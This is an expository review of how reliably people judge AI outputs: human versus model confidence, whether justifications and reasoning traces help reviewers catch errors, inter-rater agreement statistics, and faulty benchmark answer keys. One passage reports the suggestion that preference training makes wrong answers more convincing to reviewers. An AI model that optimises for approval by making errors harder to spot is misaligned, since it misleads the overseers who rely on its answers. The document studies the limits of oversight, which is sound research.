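The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as the overconfidence described earlier. They used 350 multiple-choice questions for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, covering ten subjects from high-school to professional level. A third set had 336 trivia questions, which a small version of GPT-4o answered in a few words. Of the participants, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations, and the other 179 read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. People answering multiple-choice questions also picked their own answer after rating the model's.

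The researchers compared people's ratings with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, that confidence was the probability the model assigned to the answer it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". The calibration gap is the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between people and the model, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUC.

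| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59, compared with about 0.75 for the models' internal confidence. If people's impressions and the models' confidence each followed two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, people would catch about 17% of errors while wrongly rejecting 10% of right answers, compared with about 37% using the models' confidence. On trivia, people were almost as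 well calibrated as the model, but the gap in telling right answers from wrong ones was the largest of the three. Fixing people's calibration would therefore have done little to help them find the errors.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them tell whether it was right. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while a third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Confidence rose with each increase in length, but the average AUC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

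The improvement in the last column of the table comes from keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Nobody took part in an experiment that showed only such responses, and Steyvers and colleagues chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 across all the boundaries they tried, so that choice explains some of the rise from 0.589 to 0.694, but probably not most of it. Another 81 people, who read explanations reworded by a different method, showed the same pattern.

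The improvement came mostly from people picking up the model's own estimate from its wording, so it doesn't show that they got better at checking answers. They were still worse than the model's internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate either. People chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. Those who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers in it. The participants were lay people facing difficult questions, and specialists might do much better, but a lay overseer in this position can't catch an error that the model is confident about.

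### Whether a justification helps

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of error verifiability, which is whether the justification a model usually gives with its answer helps the reader spot mistakes. Raters judge each answer first without its justification and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was right. For each group, they calculate the share of verdicts that were correct with the justification. Their measure, $v_{\text{bal}}$, is the simple average of those four shares.

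The equal weights keep raters from scoring well with some simple strategies. A rater who accepts everything is right in both groups of correct answers and wrong in the other two, which gives 0.5. A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict also gets 0.5. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped. A rater who judged each answer afresh without using the justification, and was right 80% of the time in every group, would have a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of 0.8.

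Most of the results come from three small language models used in place of human raters. Training made the models that wrote the answers much more accurate but barely improved $v_{\text{bal}}$. In one model's solutions to grade-school maths problems, raters who had the justification caught 71.7% of the errors that the first check had missed, but only 60.2% after a further round of training on preferences between answers. More capable models also tended to score lower.

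Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more convincing, which fits the worry that optimising for approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to notice. But a model that improves also stops making the mistakes that are easiest to spot, so its remaining errors may be harder to see even if its writing is no more convincing. Sorting by the first verdict only roughly adjusts for this.

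Rewriting the justifications for style gave inconsistent results, and on the grade-school problems every such rewrite lowered the score. Adding information worked better. For maths, the researchers rewrote each justification to show where the model's other attempts at the problem disagreed, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09.

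They also tested 19 undergraduates on answers to competition maths problems. Half the answers were right, and each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. Accuracy was 83.6% without the justification and 80.9% with it, a difference of four verdicts out of 152 in each condition. These students had passed a maths test and could often solve the problems themselves. When the language-model raters had to answer without working through the problem, a justification raised their accuracy from 55% to about 85%. Justifications may therefore help judges who can't work out the answer, but those judges are also the most vulnerable to a convincing wrong answer.

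### Whether readers can use a model's reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning, or trace, before they answer. People often argue that visible reasoning makes oversight easier because readers can check the steps as well as the conclusion. This argument holds only if bad reasoning goes with wrong answers, and if readers can find the bad step, can tell which steps the model relied on, and have time to read the whole trace.

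#### Bad reasoning and wrong answers

Invalid reasoning is a weaker sign of a wrong answer than it seems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports experiments on grade-school maths in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, even though the models had trained only on valid examples. A reader who spotted every flaw and rejected those answers would wrongly reject almost a third of the correct answers to those problems.

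Other models in these experiments were trained on problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. They never wrote a valid reasoning trace, but they still solved 82% of problems like those in training. The models were specially trained for the research, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems. The argument is also stronger when the reasoning is good, because if every step is valid and the starting facts are true, the answer is right, however the model actually arrived at it.

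#### Finding the bad step

People can often find an explicit mistake in a short solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students each check ten solutions to grade-school maths problems. With plain text, 73.5% of their verdicts were right and they identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram of the same reasoning, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%.

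Nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90% on the verdicts, better than either group. A format could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The scores for locating the error are more convincing, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The diagram also improved these scores more than the verdict scores, which suspicion alone doesn't easily explain.

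Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had each person judge two right and two wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems. The 43 people who read ordinary reasoning judged only 68% of solutions correctly, against 50% for guessing. Another 37 read reasoning divided into self-contained steps and judged 62% correctly. The difference could be due to chance, but the second group found the format significantly easier and more useful. The restructured reasoning was about three times as long, which may be why it didn't improve accuracy.

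Displaying a model's reasoning helps readers least when the flaw is a missing step. Park and colleagues found that, across all verdicts, readers caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of missing steps, and wrongly flagged 15.5% of sound reasoning. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of them, though some of these steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

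#### Telling which steps mattered

An overseer might also read a trace to learn why a model did something. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this, using reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on simple maths problems. For a given later sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed substantially, they counted the deleted sentence as one that the model depended on. Eighty graduates each answered 50 questions, choosing which of four earlier sentences had this effect on a later one.

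Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Taking longer didn't help, nor did a technical background or experience with AI. At least half the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was right on only 40% of those. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% for Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

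The score below chance suggests that people were looking for something other than what the test measured. In one example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". A reader would naturally choose an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, but the correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Deleting that remark changed what the model wrote next, whereas without the earlier sentence the model could still get the distance from the original question. The participants may have fully understood the logic of the solution.

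The models also solved every problem in the test correctly, so the 29% doesn't measure how well people find errors. It is a reason to doubt anyone who reads a trace and concludes that the model did something *because* of a particular sentence. A judge can check whether an argument is valid without knowing which sentences influenced the model.

#### Having time to read it

The students in the maths experiment by Zhou and colleagues took about 65 seconds to check a plain-text solution of four to seven steps, or roughly 12 seconds a step. At that pace, a trace of 100 steps would take 20 minutes. It would probably take longer, because long traces double back and revise earlier claims. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to diagnose a faulty trace. Several complained about its length, and four said they couldn't connect its conclusions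 to its premises.

Summarizing reasoning traces makes them easier to follow but may not help people judge the answers. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found in user studies that people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to interpret and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations of them. Schröppel's readers preferred the clearer format too, but they judged the solutions no more accurately. A summary can also leave out the faulty step, and readers would then have to notice that something was missing.

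## Agreement between judges and what it leaves out

Measuring calibration or discrimination requires an answer key. When there isn't one, researchers often have two people judge the same outputs and report how often they agree. High agreement means the verdict doesn't depend much on who gives it, but both judges can still be wrong. The usual way of reporting agreement can also make it look much better than it is.

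### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 outputs, each accepts 95, and they agree on 92. They must both accept 91 outputs and both reject one, while each rejects four that the other accepts. They therefore agree on only one of the nine outputs that at least one of them rejects.

Most of the 92% would occur by chance. If each reviewer accepted 95% of outputs at random without reading them, both would accept 0.95² = 90.25% of outputs and both would reject 0.05² = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

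$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here it is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works through a similar case, in which two experts each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.44, far above the earlier 0.16 even though these experts agree slightly less often. If both judges pass every output, they agree 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

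Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two verdicts picked at random from the whole pool. For yes-or-no verdicts, a pair counts as 0 if the verdicts match and 1 if they don't. The two reviewers above have a $D_o$ of 0.08. Their pool has 190 acceptances and 10 rejections, so $D_e$ is 2 × 190 × 10/(200 × 199) ≈ 0.095, and alpha is also about 0.16. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts, and it can use the squared difference between two grades so that large gaps count for more. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

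Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when one verdict is rare. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For the two reviewers, that estimate is only 9.5%, and their AC1 is 0.91. The choice of measure also matters in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time when asked whether a response was complete, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. In *MTBBench* (2025), ten cancer specialists reviewed exam questions, and their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 depending on the measure.

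For oversight, the lower number is usually more useful. An overseer is meant to reject bad outputs, but AC1 is high largely because both reviewers accepted the same 91 outputs, which may all have been easy to judge. Publishing the four counts (91, 1, 4 and 4) would be even better, since they show directly that the reviewers rejected the same output only once.

A similar percentage can also reflect much stronger agreement. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts checked a sample of the reference answers. One pair agreed on 91.5% of them with a kappa of 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed on only about 52% by chance. The experts must have used both verdicts often, which made them much less likely to agree by chance.

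### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.9² = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1² = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two fairly good judges can therefore disagree on almost one item in five.

Judges rarely make their mistakes independently, though. They may have had the same training, follow the same instructions or fall for the same fluent argument. Let $e$ be the average error rate of the two judges, $b$ the share of items on which both are wrong, and $d$ the share on which they disagree. On a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, exactly one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so

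$$e = \frac{d}{2} + b.$$

The table applies this to two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time.

| How their mistakes overlap | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 82% |
| Half of each judge's mistakes are shared | 5% | 90% |
| All mistakes are shared | 10% | 100% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but agreement rises from 82% to 100% as their errors increasingly fall on the same items. Agreement therefore gives a minimum error rate of $d/2$ but no useful maximum. Calculating the actual error rate also requires $b$, which we can't measure by comparing the judges with each other.

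*TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading statements extracted from text, warns that graders may agree because they have misunderstood a guideline in the same way. *VERITYGATE* (2026) may contain a small example. Three people judged 25 AI-written claims about structured data, and their kappa with one another was 0.48, which is moderate. Kappa between their majority verdict and a program that checked the claims mechanically was only 0.02. The people may not have been wrong, since they were reading the prose while the program was checking its structure. But a reader could not tell from the 0.48 alone that they were applying a different standard from the program's.

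### Experts grading mathematical proofs

Judges should find it relatively easy to agree on mathematical proofs, because a proof is either valid or not and experts largely share the same standards. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.80 if both judges accepted 43% of the proofs, which is the share of correct proofs in the whole collection.

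Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the judges made mistakes independently. The lowest possible error rate is 4.8%, half the rate at which they disagreed. If both judges had also missed a flaw in another 5% of proofs, the true error rate would be nearly 10%.

After the first several hundred proofs, judges also saw a list of possible problems that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had written for each proof. Two judges who relied on the list could both miss an error that wasn't on it. Dekoninck and colleagues found that judges' verdicts did not move significantly closer to o4-mini's own after they introduced the lists. This is fairly good evidence that the lists didn't sway verdicts overall, but it doesn't rule out errors that both the judges and o4-mini missed.

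Judges can also reject the same proof for different reasons. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two qualified mathematicians independently checked 180 AI-written answers to university-level exercises. They agreed on whether to accept an answer 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. When both rejected an answer, they named the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and the steps they named were at most one apart 76.9% of the time. The sample deliberately included many borderline answers, so agreement on typical ones may be higher. Still, a developer training a model on these experts' judgments would get much more consistent data from their verdicts than from the errors they identified.

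In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians grade AI solutions to research-level problems they wrote themselves. To test the grading, the researchers had several people independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of gradings. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. They gave exactly the same grade for overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3, 56.2% of the time.

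The 66.7% agreement overstates the graders' reliability because some of it would occur by chance. If each grader found faulty logic in half the solutions, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.33. If each found it in 30% of them, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa about 0.21. Some of the disagreement arose because a second grader didn't know that a theorem the AI cited was real and relevant. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer such mistakes from the people who wrote the problems, who normally do the grading. They are probably right, but someone grading alone can make other mistakes that nobody would notice.

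In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs for university-level problems. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs and a third settled disagreements. Proofs were scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and needed at least 0.9 to pass. Under the rubric, a proof gets 0.9 if its one small flaw is an oversight, such as an unexplained fact, and 0.75 if the flaw is a logical error. Two experts could notice the same gap and still disagree on whether the proof passes, because one thinks the missing step is too obvious to need stating. A third expert can settle the score without making the boundary between an oversight and a logical error any clearer.

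Agreement was lowest in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026), which compared two independent sets of expert grades for 65 answers written by students, not AI. On a scale from 0 to 5, the grades matched exactly on 32.3% of answers and were within one point on 72.3%. The students had deliberately included common misconceptions in some answers. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) found that two reviewers agreed exactly about 45% of the time when they graded 171 student answers with the same rubric.

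### Why the scale matters

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a finer scale gives graders more ways to differ. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts used an even finer scale, from 0 to 7, to grade 48 solutions to olympiad problems, after the researchers had inserted errors into correct proofs. The last two columns of the table show how often two people would agree if they picked every grade at random with equal probability.

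| Study | Scale | Same grade | Within one point | Same grade by guessing | Within one point by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | – | 50% | – |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0–3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Gohr and colleagues | 0–5 | 32.3% | 72.3% | 17% | 44% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0–7 | 58% | 85% | 12.5% | 34% |

Real graders favour some grades over others, so the true chance levels are higher than those in the table. The main text of *IMProofBench* describes agreement on overall progress as about 90%, which matches the within-one-point figure. This is not equivalent to the 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus, because guessers would be within one point of each other on a four-grade scale 62.5% of the time. One point on that scale is also the difference between a complete solution and an incomplete one.

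The scale can't fully explain the difference, because the olympiad graders used the finest scale and still matched far more often than the graders of student answers. The olympiad graders had a marking scheme that assigned points to particular steps, and the inserted errors corresponded to particular deductions. The graders of student answers had to distinguish "minor mistakes" from "significant errors or gaps", which is much more subjective. With only 48 and 65 answers, each exact-match figure could also be off by more than ten percentage points by chance.

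For graded scores, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a scale from 0 to 7, a seven-point gap counts 49 times as much as a one-point gap. Ospanov and colleagues also had experts grade 50 proofs into which an AI had inserted errors. Those experts gave the same grade to only 51% of the proofs, compared with 58% for the first set, but their grades were never more than one point apart. Quadratic weighted kappa was slightly higher as a result, at 0.78 compared with 0.76. Which pair of experts is more consistent depends on whether a one-point difference matters for the decision being made.

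Another option is to merge grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) reduced grades from 0 to 7 to four classes (7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0) to limit the noise from fine-grained scoring. Two graders who give 6 and 4 then count as agreeing, while two who give 4 and 3 still count as disagreeing, even though their grades were closer. Averaging hides even more disagreement. The paper reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between an AI grader's scores and experts' scores when each model's grades were averaged over 30 problems, and it notes that averaging smooths out variation in individual grades. Averages are fine for ranking models, but they don't help an overseer who has to accept or reject a single proof.

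### Professional and preference judgements

OpenAI released two large benchmarks in 2025 that depend on professional judgement. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for good answers to health questions and checked chatbots' answers against some of those criteria. For GDPval, people with experience in an industry compared a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which was which. Agreement between judges means something different in each, because whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance is close to a factual question, while choosing the better of two business reports involves weighing accuracy, layout and tone.

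Agreement among doctors depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), clinical experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed on 83.3% of questions at the first of three levels but only 61.4% at the third. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.57. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 46% at the first level and 10% at the third. In a second, smaller set of records, first-level agreement was 75% but kappa was only 0.34, because 72.5% of the answers were "false", which made chance agreement more likely.

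Written standards help, although some are easier to apply than others. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labeled sources using editorial standards they hadn't helped write. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 when classifying the type of source but 0.69 on a second standard, barely above the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

Judges can disagree often when the criteria are broader, as in scientific peer review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, about 10% of the total. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, that amounts to 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.33, even though a paper accepted by one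 committee has only an even chance with the other.

Agreement on preference ratings has been similar for years. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, reported that raters of outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, pairs of annotators picked the same response 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. The tasks were different, so these figures don't rule out improvement, but they suggest that disagreement on more than a quarter of comparisons is normal. When annotators graded responses from 0 to 4, alpha was 0.57, too low by Krippendorff's standard to rely on one person's grade.

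If every comparison had a correct answer and mistakes were independent, 72.1% agreement would mean that each annotator chose correctly about 83% of the time. That calculation doesn't apply to questions of taste, because two people can disagree without either being wrong.

### Why judges disagree

Judges may disagree because one of them was careless, because the criteria were unclear, or because they value different things. A single agreement figure can't distinguish these causes, but researchers can test for each one separately.

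Carelessness shows up when the same person judges the same item twice. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), experts rated candidate exam questions on a five-point scale. In 168 cases, one expert happened to rate the same question more than once, and in 74 of them the ratings conflicted. Different experts gave the same rating only 32.5% of the time. Since individual experts were so inconsistent, the disagreement between them shouldn't all be attributed to differences of opinion. The paper doesn't present the ratings as reliable.

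In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, agreement stayed between 70.2% and 73.8% whichever annotator the researchers left out, so no single person accounts for the disagreement.

When judges disagree because the criteria are unclear, clarifying the criteria should help. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed disagreements throughout their project and improved the instructions where they could. Most of the remaining disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which better instructions couldn't fix. Gohr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four professors graded six undergraduate proofs. The professors differed more over how serious a mistake was than over whether there was one. A clearer marking scheme could reduce that kind of disagreement, but only by replacing the professors' own judgment about how many points to deduct for each mistake.

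Disagreements that come from different values should persist even after judges have understood the criteria and taken their time. For example, one doctor may prefer a blunt warning and another a gentle one without either being mistaken.

Many disagreements don't matter. In the myeloma study, experts examined the cases where the first two answers differed and judged that 39.2% of the differences were between interchangeable answers and 36.4% were clinically insignificant. Only 8.4% were clinically significant, and 7.0% came from an ambiguous question or ambiguous evidence. Low agreement can therefore make experts seem less reliable than they are, particularly when they write their own answers and can word the same answer differently.

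### Keeping disagreement or removing it

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise try to get one label for each item by refining the instructions, bringing in an adjudicator, or taking a majority vote. The best argument for this is that many questions have a correct answer. If one judge misses a gap in a proof and another finds it, recording the proof as "half correct" would preserve the first judge's mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that if experts can't apply a rubric consistently, a model trained to copy one of them may learn an unstable convention instead of the quality the rubric was supposed to measure.

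Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that a single label throws away information, because disagreement often reveals an ambiguous item or several reasonable readings. In a worked example in *TripleGrader*, 11 of 12 grades were between 7 and 10, but one grader gave a statement a 3 because it had changed the obligation "shall maintain" to "have". An average would have hidden the only grade that reflected the problem, so the platform sends items with widely spread grades to discussion.

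Disagreement can also mean that judges noticed different things. Kim and colleagues found that two human reviewers of the same paper seldom raised the same criticism. The overlap was 3.1% for pairs of humans and 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers. They conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives. Low overlap isn't quite the same as disagreement, since two reviewers can both be right about different flaws, but rewarding reviewers for matching each other would discourage them from raising different flaws.

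Whether to settle disagreement between judges or report it depends mostly on whether the question has an answer that doesn't depend on who is judging. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from annotators who represent the public. When judges supply evidence about a fact, their disagreement is a good reason to look again, and someone should eventually settle it. When they represent the public, a 60–40 split may be the correct result, and reporting only the majority's view misrepresents the public.

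The rate at which judges agree doesn't show whether each judge is unsure or whether judges hold firm but different views. Suppose judges call a reply harmful 60% of the time. In one group, every judge is unsure and says "harmful" at random 60% of the time. In another, 60% of judges always say "harmful" and the rest never do. Two judges from the same group agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in both cases, and the standard model of preferences used in training gives both groups the same gap in scores. Asking each judge again would distinguish the groups, because judges in the first would repeat their verdict only 52% of the time, while judges in the second would always repeat theirs.

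How developers choose which judges to drop therefore matters. Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. Dropping people who often disagree with the majority would also raise agreement, but it would remove a consistent minority along with the careless raters. This is a reasonable risk when judges are checking facts, although it can discard the one person who sees an error that everyone else has missed. On questions of value, it raises agreement by excluding people who hold minority views.

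## Errors in the experts' own reference answers

Researchers who score a judge against an answer key count every mismatch as the judge's mistake, but sometimes the key is wrong. Audits of well-known tests have found faults in anywhere from a few percent to more than a quarter of the questions.

### How experts make and audit an answer key

Typically, one expert writes a question and its answer, others review them, and someone settles any disagreement. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions, is more careful than most. In the batch described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each problem's author wrote a proof and suggested an expert to referee it. These human proofs had one referee each, while each AI-written proof had two or three, who graded it without knowing which system had produced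 it. A referee who couldn't decide whether a gap was minor had to ask whether a specialist could fix it without the fix needing review. The editors then combined the referees' reports on each AI-written proof into one verdict.

An audit of a finished answer key is most convincing if the auditors choose their sample before seeing anyone's results, bring in new experts, give them the original sources, and decide in advance how to handle disputed items. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading text affects language models, the researchers selected 150 of the 959 main items beforehand, without using the models' answers. The annotators passed 149 items and disagreed on the other, which stayed in the test unchanged.

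Finding one problem in 150 items is compatible with a true problem rate of up to almost 4%. More importantly, the annotators assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether each item followed the intended design, so they could have missed factual errors in any of the items.

The rule for handling answers that auditors disagree about can change the result by more than ten percentage points. Suppose three auditors each wrongly object to 5% of correct answers, independently. Together they will reject 14% of the correct answers if one objection is enough, but less than 1% if two are required.

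### How a faulty key changes a judge's score

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and 8% of the reference answers are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the judge matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

$$0.90 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 83.6\%$$

of questions. The judge appears to make 16.4% mistakes instead of 10%.

A judge can look more accurate than they are if their errors overlap with errors in the answer key. If the judge's error rate is $e$, the key's error rate is $k$, and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the questions, the judge's apparent accuracy is $1 - e - k + 2s$.

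| Overlap between the mistakes | Both wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82% |
| Independent | 0.8% | 83.6% |
| Judge shares half of the key's mistakes | 4% | 90% |
| Judge shares all of the key's mistakes | 8% | 98% |

A judge who shares more than half of the answer key's mistakes appears more accurate than they are. Sharing that many is plausible if the judge and the question writer had the same training.

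Errors in an answer key also make calibrated judges look overconfident. If a judge's mistakes are independent of the key's, a judge who is 95% confident and right 95% of the time would match this key on only about 88% of questions.

Errors in the answer key distort measured catch rates most when wrong outputs are rare. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the key mislabels 2% of both the wrong and the correct ones, it will mark 49 wrong outputs and 19 correct ones as wrong. A perfect overseer would reject only 49 of those 68, for an apparent catch rate of 72%. A key that is 98% accurate is therefore good enough for measuring overall accuracy but can be far too inaccurate for measuring how well people catch rare errors.

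### Audits of exam questions

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option science questions, written so that non-experts can't easily find the answers online. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant subject chose the answer in the key 65% of the time, or 74% after an adjustment for faults they identified in retrospect. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes these faults as flawed questions, but GPQA's creators described them as clear mistakes by the experts. The distinction matters because either the expert or the key could be wrong when they disagree. The remaining 26% is an unknown mixture of expert errors and errors in the key.

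The most popular part of GPQA, called Diamond, contains 198 questions on which both expert validators chose the reference answer and most non-experts didn't. This is a strong filter, since a wrong reference answer gets through only if both validators make the same mistake as the question's writer. The filter also means that those validators score 100% on Diamond, so their results there can't show how accurate experts are.

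Errors can be spread unevenly across a test, as in MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2024, Gema and colleagues rechecked samples by hand to make a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of all questions contained an error, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

The 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) were at greater risk of wrong answer keys because the organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer. Suppose 5% of submitted questions had wrong keys and the models could solve 70% of all submissions. The filter would remove 70% of the questions with correct keys but almost none of those with wrong keys, because a model's right answer would be marked wrong. Wrong keys would then make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 15%, of the remaining questions.

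In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used AI analysis and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify it fully.

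*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes the exam's organisers, who put expert disagreement at 18% on a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. They considered the second method close to FutureHouse's. Much of the apparent dispute over the error rate may therefore come from the rule for counting disagreements, but even 18% is large enough to distort a judge's score.

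Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts checked each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. If an item looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the internal experts settled on one version. Of the items, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

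Some of the 1,143 items needed changes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 keys were wrong. The share of items with a revised question or answer can be estimated from the models' results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on those items (from 14.4% to 52.5%) and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If nothing else changed, those items make up about 26% of the exam (9.95/38.0). Most of the other models' results imply almost the same share.

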